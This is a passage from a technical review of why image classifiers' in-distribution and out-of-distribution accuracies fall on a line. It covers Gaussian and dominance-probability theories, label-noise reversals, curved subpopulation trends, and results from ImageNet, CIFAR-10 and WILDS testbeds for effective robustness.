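This is again a straight line, and its intercept is negative if the new images are harder on average. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real pictures. A more basic limitation is that one number, skill, determines both accuracies. Every classifier then lies exactly on the line and ρ is always zero, so this model, unlike the Gaussian one, can't describe a robust classifier.

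### Three ways off the line

In the Gaussian model, a classifier's ρ depends on the angle between its weights and Δ. The theorem assumes that Δ is random and independent of the classifier, which makes this angle close to 90 degrees. It also assumes that the noise changes only in scale. Miller and colleagues describe three ways these assumptions can fail.

The straight line can fail if someone chooses the shift after seeing the classifiers. One simulation moved the class centers directly against the weights of one classifier, the target, with an inner product of −0.03, about ten times the typical size for a random direction. If the target has 90% ID accuracy, its probit under the shift falls from 0.897 to 0.423 and its OOD accuracy falls from 81.5% to 66.4%, giving a ρ of −15 points. Classifiers with similar weights also lose accuracy, while a classifier with weights at right angles to the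 target's is unaffected. A negative ρ of this kind mostly reflects how the test was built. ImageNet-A, which was filtered using a ResNet-50, is a real test set of roughly this type.

Pretraining can have the opposite effect. If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, the weights can point partly along Δ, which makes ρ positive. With an inner product of +0.03 and 90% ID accuracy, the same arithmetic gives 91.5% OOD accuracy, so the drop disappears. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers lay roughly on a separate line, which the theorem does not guarantee.

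A classifier whose weights point along one Δ has no advantage under another, unrelated Δ. In this model, a positive ρ therefore shows robustness to a particular shift, not robustness in general, and it comes from the data rather than from a better learning algorithm.

The line also breaks when the covariance of the data, which describes how much they vary in each direction, changes shape. Suppose the ID noise has covariance Σ, with more variation in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise of variance s² to every coordinate. The two probits are then

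probit(acc_id) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

probit(acc_ood) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

Their ratio is the same for every θ only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. In the simulation, 490 of the 500 coordinates had a variance of 1/2, the other ten had a variance of 1/200, and the shift added 1/8 to every variance. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy that uses only the 490 high-variance coordinates scores 87.4% under the shift, because the standard deviation of its noise grows by 12%. For a classifier with the same ID accuracy that uses only the other ten, the standard deviation grows fivefold and accuracy falls to 59.9%.

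Here an ordinary training choice can produce a non-zero ρ without extra data. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, which keeps ‖θ‖ small, and in the simulation classifiers with stronger L2 regularization did better under the shift. L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, did not help. But ordinary models no longer fall on a single line, so the size of ρ depends heavily on which classifiers the analyst fits the line to. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images breaks the line observed for real models in much the same way, and Miller and colleagues largely restored it by matching the covariance of the noise to that of the images.

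Real images don't follow the theory's two-Gaussian model, but researchers can check its conditions on a neural network's features, because the network's last layer is a linear classifier on them. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compares the class means and covariances of their features on clean and noisy versions of its images. If a shift only rescales the means and covariances, the cosine similarity between their clean and noisy versions is 1. For unmodified networks, it averaged 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances, and a line explained only 39% of the variance in OOD accuracy.

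Kim and colleagues then applied TENT, a method that adapts a trained network to unlabeled test images. The similarities rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and the accuracies lay almost perfectly on a line. The theory predicts the line's slope from the changes in scale. The predicted slope was 0.753, and the measured slope was 0.778. The match was looser for networks saved at different points in training (0.782 predicted, 0.838 measured). These results are the best evidence that the Gaussian conditions matter outside toy problems, although Kim and colleagues don't have a full explanation of why adaptation produces those conditions.

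### Lines from similar mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images wrong, and make no assumption about the shape of the data. They measure this overlap by the dominance probability, the share of examples that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If models with 70% and 80% accuracy made independent errors, it would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

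The argument is easiest to follow when all dominance probabilities are zero, so that a stronger model gets everything right that a weaker one does. Take three such models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The examples fall into four groups:

- 60% that all three models get right
- 10% that only the two stronger models get right
- 10% that only the strongest model gets right
- 20% that all three get wrong

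A shift changes the sizes of these groups. If fewer examples are easy enough for all three models, all three accuracies fall by the same amount, which moves the points down together without bending the line. Only changes in the two middle groups can bend it. If the shift multiplies the sizes of both by the same factor, the 70% model stays exactly on the line between the other two. It leaves the line only when one of these two groups grows relative to the other.

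The second assumption limits how far this can go. Any three models have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers on an example. Mania and Sra set aside the all-right and all-wrong patterns. For each of the other six, with probability p on the ID data and q on the OOD data, they require

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the measured values are δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. Roughly speaking, no pattern's frequency rises by more than 38% or falls by more than 31%.

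In the worst case for this example, the first middle group shrinks from 10% to 6.9% and the second grows from 10% to 13.8%. The strongest model is then 20.7 points ahead of the weakest on the shifted data. The line puts the middle model 10.35 points ahead of the weakest, but it is only 6.9 points ahead, about 3.5 points below the line. The small ν terms raise the guaranteed maximum distance from the line to 5.5 points, and moving the line toward the middle model halves that. When Mania and Sra allowed dominance probabilities of up to 5%, a numerical search gave a maximum of 8.4 points, or 4.2 after halving.

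Both assumptions are necessary for this guarantee. If the dominance probability is zero but the shift is unlimited, the three models could score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line. If the shift stays within the measured limits but the errors are independent, the models could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle one 16 points off.

The guarantee is much looser than the real trend. For a whole collection of models with zero dominance probabilities, the largest distance from the best line is at most

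(25/64)·(highest ID accuracy − lowest ID accuracy)·(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3·max(ν₁, ν₂)

The ImageNet models' accuracies range from 21% to 83%, so the guaranteed maximum deviation from the line is about 10.8 points. The actual maximum was 4.4 points for a line on the raw scale and 1.0 for a line on the probit scale. The guarantee is even weaker for CIFAR-10.1, because δ₂ has to be 1.7 to cover some rare patterns. The argument therefore explains why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie close enough to it for a ρ of two or three points to stand out.

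In theory, a model could leave the line if it gets many examples right that more accurate models miss, which means a high dominance probability, or if the shift makes the examples it is good at much more common. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP is robust because it is unlike earlier models, and researchers have since measured dominance probabilities for pretrained models.

### How the two explanations compare

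The Gaussian theorem predicts the slope and the scale on which the trend is straight, but it applies only to artificial data. Mania and Sra's argument applies to any data and any classifiers, and it allows an intercept, since a loss of easy examples lowers every model's accuracy equally. But it doesn't predict the slope, and checking its conditions requires labels for the shifted data. It also doesn't explain why models make such similar mistakes, and Mania and Sra ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else.

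Models can also line up when these conditions fail, as the Gaussian model shows. Two linear classifiers with weights at right angles make independent errors, yet in high dimensions both lie close to the same line. Similar mistakes are therefore one sufficient cause of a linear trend, and there may be others.

The excellent probit fits on real data are weak support for the Gaussian model, because a different curve fits almost as well. Mania and Sra fitted the ImageNet results with two straight pieces on the raw scale and explained 99.7% of the variance, against 99.8% for the probit line. A different theoretical model also leads to a different scale. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that OOD error increases monotonically with ID error for a family of regularized linear models. For classification, the relationship is linear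 only after transforming each error rate R to sec²(πR), which is neither the probit nor the logit.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, extend the Gaussian theory to agreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer. Agreement often follows the same line as accuracy, and it can be measured without labels. They prove that when accuracies scatter away from their line, agreements must scatter in proportion. An analyst could therefore notice a broken line before labeling any shifted data.

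### Shifts that bend or reverse the trend

Spurious features predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after the diagnosis. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when a spurious correlation separates two parts of a population, the trend between accuracies on the two parts can bend into a moon shape. Agreement between models then follows a different moon-shaped curve, above the one for accuracy. It can therefore show that the accuracy trend is no longer a straight line, but it can't substitute for the missing accuracies.

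The trend can also slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study linear classifiers whose inputs contain a few signal features and many nuisance features irrelevant to the label. The shift changes only the nuisance features. A classifier trained on clean labels can mostly ignore them, but one that fits every wrong label in a noisy training set has to use them to memorize the errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift then flips a correct positive prediction with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ increases with the number of nuisance features the classifier uses. More training data can therefore raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy, because it also adds wrong labels to memorize.

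They tested this by training more than 400 networks on satellite images with an artificial correlation between region and label. When the label noise probability was 0.5 and training continued until the networks fitted every label, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The trend was positive without label noise, and weaker but still positive with noise if training stopped before the networks had memorized the noisy labels.

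The theorem needs one strong assumption, that the average shift pushes against the classifier's nuisance weights. Miller and colleagues rule out this alignment by making Δ random and independent. Sanyal and colleagues are right that a shift will rarely be exactly neutral, but in high dimensions a random shift is very nearly neutral. In their satellite experiment, the artificial correlation provides the alignment. The result is therefore a warning about noisy data that contain shortcuts, and gives no reason to expect a downward trend on ImageNet-V2.

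In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shifted test set can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that under those conditions ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined do have one, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a method removes spurious correlations, though a benchmark with a tight line can still measure other kinds of robustness. This is a problem for effective robustness, which needs a tight line as its baseline, because the test sets that best expose shortcuts are the least likely to have one.

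## How well one line fits in large collections of models

Theory gives conditions under which models should fall on a line, but only measurement can show whether they do on a given pair of real test sets. Most of the evidence comes from two testbeds, which are large collections of models evaluated on the same data. Taori and colleagues gathered ImageNet models that others had already trained. Miller and colleagues reused that collection and trained thousands more models on other tasks.

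### 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues divide their models into three groups:

- 78 standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any robustness method
- 86 models with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, special augmentation or a modified architecture
- 30 models trained on much more data, such as a billion Instagram images or the full ImageNet collection with its 21,841 classes

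These numbers add up to 194, not 204. Taori and colleagues label 88 models as standard in the appendix, which accounts for the other ten. Eight of the 88 are ResNet-50s trained on only some of the ImageNet images or classes. These eight are missing from the paper's table of accuracies, so they probably make up most of the difference.

The fit uses only the standard models, because including a robust model would raise the baseline it is compared with. The line's r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that it explains on the logit scale, was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust.

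Even with an r² of 1.00, the standard models don't lie exactly on the ImageNet-V2 line. Their ρ ranges from about −0.9 points for a wide version of ResNet-101 to +1.0 for GoogLeNet, an older network. Four ResNet-50 models with ordinary training, all about 76% accurate on ImageNet, range from −0.77 to +0.31. Much of this scatter could be sampling error, which is about one point for a test set of 10,000 images.

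The highest scores on ImageNet-V2 are not much larger than that. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions to the trend are networks mentioned earlier that were trained on extra data: the ResNet-152 (2.1), the Instagram networks (about 1.5) and the EfficientNet-L2 (1.1).

Extra data does not reliably produce a positive ρ, however. The ResNet-101 with a ρ of −0.23 was trained on the same 300 million images as the EfficientNet-L2. In the published table, 13 of the 30 models with more data score above one point, and at least eight score below zero. Five of those eight are BiT-M networks, which were trained on the full ImageNet collection and score between −0.31 and −1.35. The interventions helped even less on this shift. Of the 86 models with an intervention, none that beats a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet has a ρ above 0.75.

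Taori and colleagues later corrected two errors in their data, according to the change log of *imagenet testbed*, the study's public code repository. ImageNet accuracies on the ObjectNet classes had been about one point too low. This hardly affects comparisons within the paper, because the error moved the models and the line together. But comparing a new model's correctly measured accuracy with the old line would make the model look about a point less robust than it is. The other error made some models' YTBB-Robust accuracies erratic, which may have contributed to the line's poor fit on that dataset.

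### More than 3,000 models on other tasks

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, some of them on partly trained models. Their CIFAR-10 collection is a harder test of the line than a set of similar neural networks would be, because it includes many convolutional networks but also nearest-neighbor classifiers, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression, all four working directly on the pixels. These older methods are much less accurate than the networks but follow the same line.

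The table gives the fits on the probit scale. The last column is √(1 − R²), written as a percentage. It is the standard deviation of the models' distances from the line divided by the standard deviation of their OOD scores.

| Task | Shifted test set | Models | R² | Scatter left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 | 5 |
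| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (nine shared classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 456 | 0.995 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 24 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 | 6 |
| YCB-Objects (position and rotation of an object) | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 | 16 |
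| FMoW-WILDS (land use in satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 | 13 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animals in camera-trap photos), pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 | 34 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 | 68 |

iWildCam has two rows because pretrained models follow their own line on that dataset. Part of the scatter in those rows is probably measurement error, because the score is an average over species and many of the 182 species have ten or fewer test photos.

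A line that closely fits one set of models may not hold for weaker or more accurate ones. Miller and colleagues added some very weak classifiers to the ImageNet testbed and compared them with the line for standard networks. The weak models were close to the line on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but deviated from it on ObjectNet and YTBB-Robust. The trend is also uncertain at high accuracy, since the two most accurate CIFAR-10 models fell below the line on CIFAR-10.2 and above it on CIFAR-10.1. Both had used extra unlabeled images, so Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the deviations came from the data or from a bend in the trend.

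### What a high R² means for a score

R² compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the models:

R² = 1 − (variance of the residuals) / (variance of the OOD accuracies)

R² depends on how varied the models in the testbed are. As a rough illustration, suppose that OOD accuracies on the raw percentage scale have a standard deviation of 15 points. An R² of 0.99 then leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and an R² of 0.95 leaves 3.4 points. If the same 1.5-point residuals occurred among models whose accuracies had a standard deviation of only 5 points, R² would be 0.91. Adding very weak models that lie near the line can therefore raise R² without making predictions for the strong models more precise.

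A high R² shows that ID accuracy explains most of the differences in OOD accuracy across the whole testbed. This is enough to reject a claim of robustness based only on higher OOD accuracy. But to judge a ρ of two points, an analyst needs the size of the residuals in points, preferably among models with similar ID accuracy.

Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, every model trained only on ID data, by minimizing the average loss on the training set, has a true OOD accuracy within one point of the probit line. Their results support the conjecture, but they don't prove it.

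The restriction to ordinary training is necessary because it is easy to build a useless model that lies above the line. Miller and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sometimes ignores the picture and guesses at random. If a CIFAR-10 model with 90% ID accuracy and the expected 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1 does this half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 44.8%. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 38.4% for a model at 50%, so the guessing model has a ρ of +6.4 points even though its OOD accuracy has fallen by almost 35 points.

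### Tissue slides from another hospital

One line fits badly on Camelyon17-WILDS, where a model decides whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains tumor. The training and ID test patches come from three hospitals, and the OOD patches come from another hospital with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95%, and that the linear fit had an R² of 0.40.

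Suppose the line predicts 75% OOD accuracy for a model with 95% ID accuracy. Models without a robustness method would then have a ρ anywhere between −25 and +20 points, so a new method with a ρ of +10 would not stand out. The differences in OOD accuracy still matter to a hospital choosing among these models, but a single ρ value gives little reason to credit the method.

Miller and colleagues looked for the source of the scatter by changing the training:

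| Change | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Average over ten training runs | 0.39 |
| Stop training at the best ID validation accuracy, then average | 0.77 |
| Pretrain on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Vary the colors of training patches | 0.77 |
| Vary the colors, then average over ten runs | 0.95 |

Random differences between training runs cannot be the main explanation, since averaging across runs barely changed the original result. Color variation made the trend much tighter, presumably because it imitates the differences in staining. It also gave every model fairly high ID accuracy, so it is unclear whether the tight trend would extend to weaker models.

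The test set may be part of the problem. It has 85,054 patches, which would normally make the sampling error tiny, but they come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide look alike, so a model that misclassifies one will probably misclassify many. Miller and colleagues imitated this with pictures of airplanes and cats, building test sets of 10,000 images from distorted copies of a few originals. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more. Training on copies of just two originals per class hurt the fit much less, with an R² of 0.89. This suggests that the usual confidence intervals, which treat every patch as an independent example, are far too narrow for Camelyon17.

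A flawed ID test set can also weaken the trend. An early version of iWildCam randomly split photos from the same cameras between the training and ID test sets. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so nearly identical photos ended up in both sets. Fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores, which made the trend almost vertical. The correlation was much stronger in the later version, which splits the photos by date. Some training settings also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause.

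### The knee in ImageNet-A

Accuracy on ImageNet-A follows a clear trend, but the trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this bend a knee and fit separate lines below and above it.

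A single straight line would be too high near the knee and too low at both ends, so the weakest and strongest models would look robust and those close to ResNet-50 would look fragile, only because of how the images were selected.

The piecewise fit removes this problem, but its steep upper piece magnifies errors in ID accuracy. The 200 classes have 10,000 ordinary validation images, so a model with 95% ID accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.4 points. Each point of ID accuracy adds eight points to predicted ImageNet-A accuracy, so the prediction is uncertain by more than ±3 points, in addition to any error in the ImageNet-A score itself.

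### Vertical, horizontal and downward trends

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on many more datasets and tested them under shift. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, sort the results into four patterns. The last column of the table shows what each pattern means for effective robustness.

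| Pattern | Example | Explanation by Teney and colleagues | Consequence for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art and sketches | The shift is mild | ρ works as intended |
| Vertical line | Sketches and photos | Several kinds of feature work equally well on ID data, but not on OOD data | ID accuracy predicts almost nothing, so ρ mostly reflects OOD accuracy |
| Horizontal line | Infographics and quick drawings | The shift is too severe for any of the models | β is low everywhere, so ρ is OOD accuracy minus a constant |
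| No clear trend | Two wildlife camera locations | As for the vertical line, but ID accuracy varies too | ρ mostly records scatter |

Wenzel and colleagues found no downward trend, in which models with higher ID accuracy do worse under shift. Teney and colleagues argue that such trends exist and that earlier studies missed them because they looked at too narrow a range of models.

Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. They used ten retraining seeds for each combination of network and number of passes, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They also trained 24,000 models with an added penalty that pushes the classifiers in a group to rely on different features.

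For almost every pretrained network, longer retraining went with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The varied models covered a wider range and made the pattern much clearer. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes, and put all ten pretrained networks in one plot, the points formed a vertical line and the downward trends were no longer visible.

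This is good evidence that pooling can hide a trade-off within each network. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models in general, because their ID accuracy hardly varied and the trend was often visible only in enlarged plots. Camelyon17 is also an unusually unstable test. Teney and colleagues found downward trends on four of five further datasets. On one of these, Waterbirds, a trade-off is unsurprising because the dataset is artificial and its makers reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test set. The evidence is more convincing for classifying preprint abstracts from a different time period, where the trade-off appeared both within and between training methods.

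The objection about selection could also apply to public ImageNet models. People usually publish them because they score well on ImageNet, so a model that gave up ID accuracy for robustness might never enter a testbed. But Taori and colleagues included many less accurate models with robustness interventions, and most of them stay near the ImageNet-V2 line. Miller and colleagues also evaluated networks on CIFAR-10.2 after every pass through the training data and found them on the usual line. A hidden downward trend is therefore a serious possibility for shifts like Camelyon17 but unlikely for the replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

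*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent testbed that covers a much wider range of shifts, with 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, including Camelyon17, Waterbirds and the main ImageNet variants. Yu, Li and colleagues built it to compare ten methods of predicting OOD performance without labels, one of which uses the agreement between models described earlier. Most of the methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, so an analyst who wants a baseline for a new natural shift still needs labeled examples from it.

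## What controlled training experiments do to the line

The models in a large testbed differ in many ways at once, so a good fit does not show which differences matter. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the amount of training data, and record whether models move along the line or off it. A change that moves them off the line alters their effective robustness ρ, even if nobody intended it to improve robustness. If the baseline models differ in that respect, the line becomes misleading.

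### Less training and less data

Miller and colleagues took three kinds of CIFAR-10 model with low, moderate and high accuracy: a linear classifier on raw pixels, a random-features model and a ResNet. They compared each variant's accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 with the line from their main testbed. They varied:

- the settings, including the strength of regularization, the number of random features (from 1 to 16,384), and the ResNet's depth, learning rate and momentum
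- the training duration, by testing each ResNet after every one of 350 passes through the data
- the amount of training data, using random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images, or 2% to 80% (the paper's main text gives the lower end as 1%)

All three changes moved models along the line, with an R² of 0.99 each time. The same held for CINIC-10 and simulated fog. On the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, R² was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

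The accuracy drop under the shift still changes along the line. On the CIFAR-10.1 line of Andreassen and colleagues, if a smaller training set cuts a network's ID accuracy from 95% to 80%, the expected drop grows from about 7 points to almost 14, while effective robustness ρ stays at zero.

The result is useful for building a baseline. The zero-shot CLIP model in the earlier example scores about 60% on ImageNet, well below most modern ImageNet networks. An analyst can produce baseline models near that accuracy by stopping training early or using less data, because these networks still fall on the line. This justifies the weaker models that Shi and colleagues train for their baselines, and the many ResNets of this kind that Miller and colleagues added to the ImageNet testbed.

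The subsets have to be random, though. A random subset of CIFAR-10 is a smaller sample from the same distribution, and in the Gaussian theory a classifier trained on it is still independent of the shift. A subset containing only the clearest pictures would have a different distribution, which these experiments did not test. The result may not carry over to every shift, either. On ObjectNet, very weak models deviated from the line for standard networks, so adding them to the baseline could change its slope.

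### Noise with the same covariance as the images

Miller and colleagues also kept the models fixed and changed the shift. They added two kinds of Gaussian noise, of similar magnitude, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction. Covariance-matched noise varies most in the directions in which the images vary most. R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise. The scatter left around the line, measured by √(1 − R²), fell from 75% to 26% of the models' spread.

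The Gaussian model explains why matching should help. If the data have covariance Σ and the shift adds noise with covariance cΣ, the total is (1 + c)Σ, and a linear classifier's accuracy becomes

probit(acc_ood) = θᵀμ / √((1 + c)·θᵀΣθ) = probit(acc_id) / √(1 + c)

Every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor, whatever its weights, so all of them lie on one line. With isotropic noise, the factor depends on the weights. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colors, so images vary much more in broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail. Isotropic noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a classifier that relies on fine detail loses more accuracy than one that doesn't, even if the two were equally accurate without the noise.

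The same models appear in both comparisons, so the difference in fit must come from the noise. But covariance probably explains only part of why some shifts fit better than others. An R² of 0.93 is well below the 0.990 for simulated fog, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why many corruptions give straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The experiment helps explain a poor fit, but analysts can't use it to improve one because they can't adjust the covariance of a natural shift.

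### Wrong labels that reverse the trend

In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues randomly flipped some of the training labels in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a network has to sort into those below five and the rest. They also gave each digit a color that partly depended on its label. Color matched the label for 35% of the digits in one training group and 70% in the other. In the test data, color matched the label for only 10% of the digits, and the labels were correct.

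The networks were between 16 and 2,048 units wide, and all trained until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

The satellite experiment, which used a label noise probability of 0.5, also had controls that help separate the causes. The training images showed five types of site, and 90% of the images followed an artificial pairing of region and label. The OOD images were the dataset's original test set, which consists of later images and lacks the pairing.

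| Training | Trend between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, regional pairing, every label fitted | Downward |
| No added noise, regional pairing, every label fitted | Upward |
| Noisy labels, regional pairing, some labels not fitted | Upward, but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no regional pairing | Almost none |

Satellite images normally give a very tight upward trend, so the last row shows that heavy label noise was enough to destroy the line even without a shortcut. The trend turned downward only when the noise, the shortcut and the exact fit occurred together.

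Early stopping helps because it keeps the network from memorizing many of the wrong labels, so the network depends less on features that the shift changes. The third row also includes narrower networks and networks with stronger regularization, so it doesn't test early stopping alone. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that even partly fitting the wrong labels does some damage, which would explain why the upward trend was weaker there.

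A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme compared with Guo's estimate that 11.1% of labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common.

### What the proof requires

In the proof, a linear classifier predicts the positive class if its score, the weighted sum of its features, is above zero. Suppose it gives non-zero weight to k nuisance features, and the shift adds a random amount to each of them. Sanyal and colleagues need three conditions:

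- Each of the k nuisance weights has an absolute size between τ and M. (This τ is unrelated to relative robustness.)
- The average shift pushes against the weights, lowering the score by at least γ times the sum of their absolute sizes.
- No positive score is larger than τγk before the shift.

The absolute weights add up to at least τk, so the shift lowers the score by at least τγk on average. By the third condition, that is enough to cancel any positive score. The random parts of the shift are independent across features and largely average out when k is large. If C is the largest positive score and σ limits the spread of the shift in each feature, the prediction flips with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

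Γ = k·(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, suppose a classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of size 0.1, and that γ = 0.25 and σ = 0.2. The shift lowers its score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 on average. If C = 2, then Γ is 3.1, and the shift flips a positive prediction at least 95% of the time. With 50 such features, the score drops by 1.25 on average, and an example with a score of 2 will usually still be classified as positive.

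The third condition doesn't have to hold for every example. If only some examples have small scores, a version of the result still holds for those. Label noise affects the first condition, but the theory has a gap here. Sanyal and colleagues prove for one type of classifier that fitting noisy labels makes the largest nuisance weight big, but the theorem needs a lower limit on every nuisance weight in use. Their simulations partly fill this gap. With one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more label noise increased both the number of nuisance features in use and their average weight, and the increase was faster with larger training sets.

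The second condition is that the shift aligns with the classifier's weights, which is unlikely if the shift is random. In their simulation, Sanyal and colleagues aimed the shift at each trained classifier's weights separately, so each classifier had a different OOD distribution. Effective robustness compares models on one shared test set, and a single shift cannot be aimed at all of them unless their weights are similar. As Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from the weights, the upward trend gradually returned.

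Where a downward trend does occur, the baseline function β falls as ID accuracy rises. A model that gains ID accuracy while its OOD accuracy stays the same would then gain ρ, whereas it would lose ρ on an ordinary upward-sloping line.

### A curved trend when subgroups change size

Under a subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same subgroups in different proportions. *Accuracy on the Curve* covers six such datasets, with 500 models for each, spanning five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training durations. One dataset tests telling cats from dogs, and in its training images 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors.

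On part of the moon-shaped curve, models that did better on the majority subgroup did worse on the minority subgroup. For the three datasets with a spurious link between subgroup and label, the curve bent strongly and stayed bent on the probit scale. For the other three, it bent slightly and became straight on the probit scale.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that the spurious link causes the trend to bend. The task was to decide whether the subject of a CIFAR-10 picture moves by air (airplanes and birds) or by land (cars and horses). Every training set had 10,000 images, split evenly between the two classes, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The researchers changed only how strongly being a vehicle was linked to moving by air. The stronger this link was, the more the trend bent, even though the numbers of vehicles and animals stayed the same.

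It is surprising that the models form a curve, because simple mixtures could fill the area beside it. Two models, A and C, can be mixed by tossing a biased coin for each picture to decide which one answers. The mixture's accuracy on each subgroup is a weighted average of theirs, so changing the bias of the coin produces every point on the straight segment between them. Yet none of the 500 ordinary training runs ended up near such a segment.

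The same construction shows how a straight baseline can be wrong. In its main setting, *Accuracy on the Curve* measures ID accuracy on 90% majority and 10% minority examples, and OOD accuracy on equal shares of each. Suppose three ordinary models, A, B and C, have the invented subgroup accuracies below, and an analyst fits a line to the logits of their ID and OOD accuracies in the usual way.

| Model | Majority (%) | Minority (%) | ID (%) | OOD (%) | OOD predicted by line (%) | ρ (points) |
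|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 60.7 | +4.3 |
| B | 85 | 50 | 81.5 | 67.5 | 73.4 | −5.9 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 89.1 | +0.9 |
| Fair-coin mixture of A and C | 82.5 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 73.4 | +4.1 |

Models A and B differ by ten points of ρ, although both are ordinary models on the same curve. The line raises ρ for models near the ends and lowers it for those in the middle. The mixture has the same ID accuracy as B, so a baseline that followed the curve would predict 67.5% for it and give it a ρ of +10. But the mixture is useless in practice because model C alone is better on both subgroups.

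The definition of ρ does not require β to be a straight line, so an analyst could fit a curve instead. This matters for judging robustness methods because, on the cat and dog dataset, models trained with three algorithms designed for distribution shift also formed a moon shape. Measured against a straight line, any of these models could look robust or fragile depending on its position along the curve.

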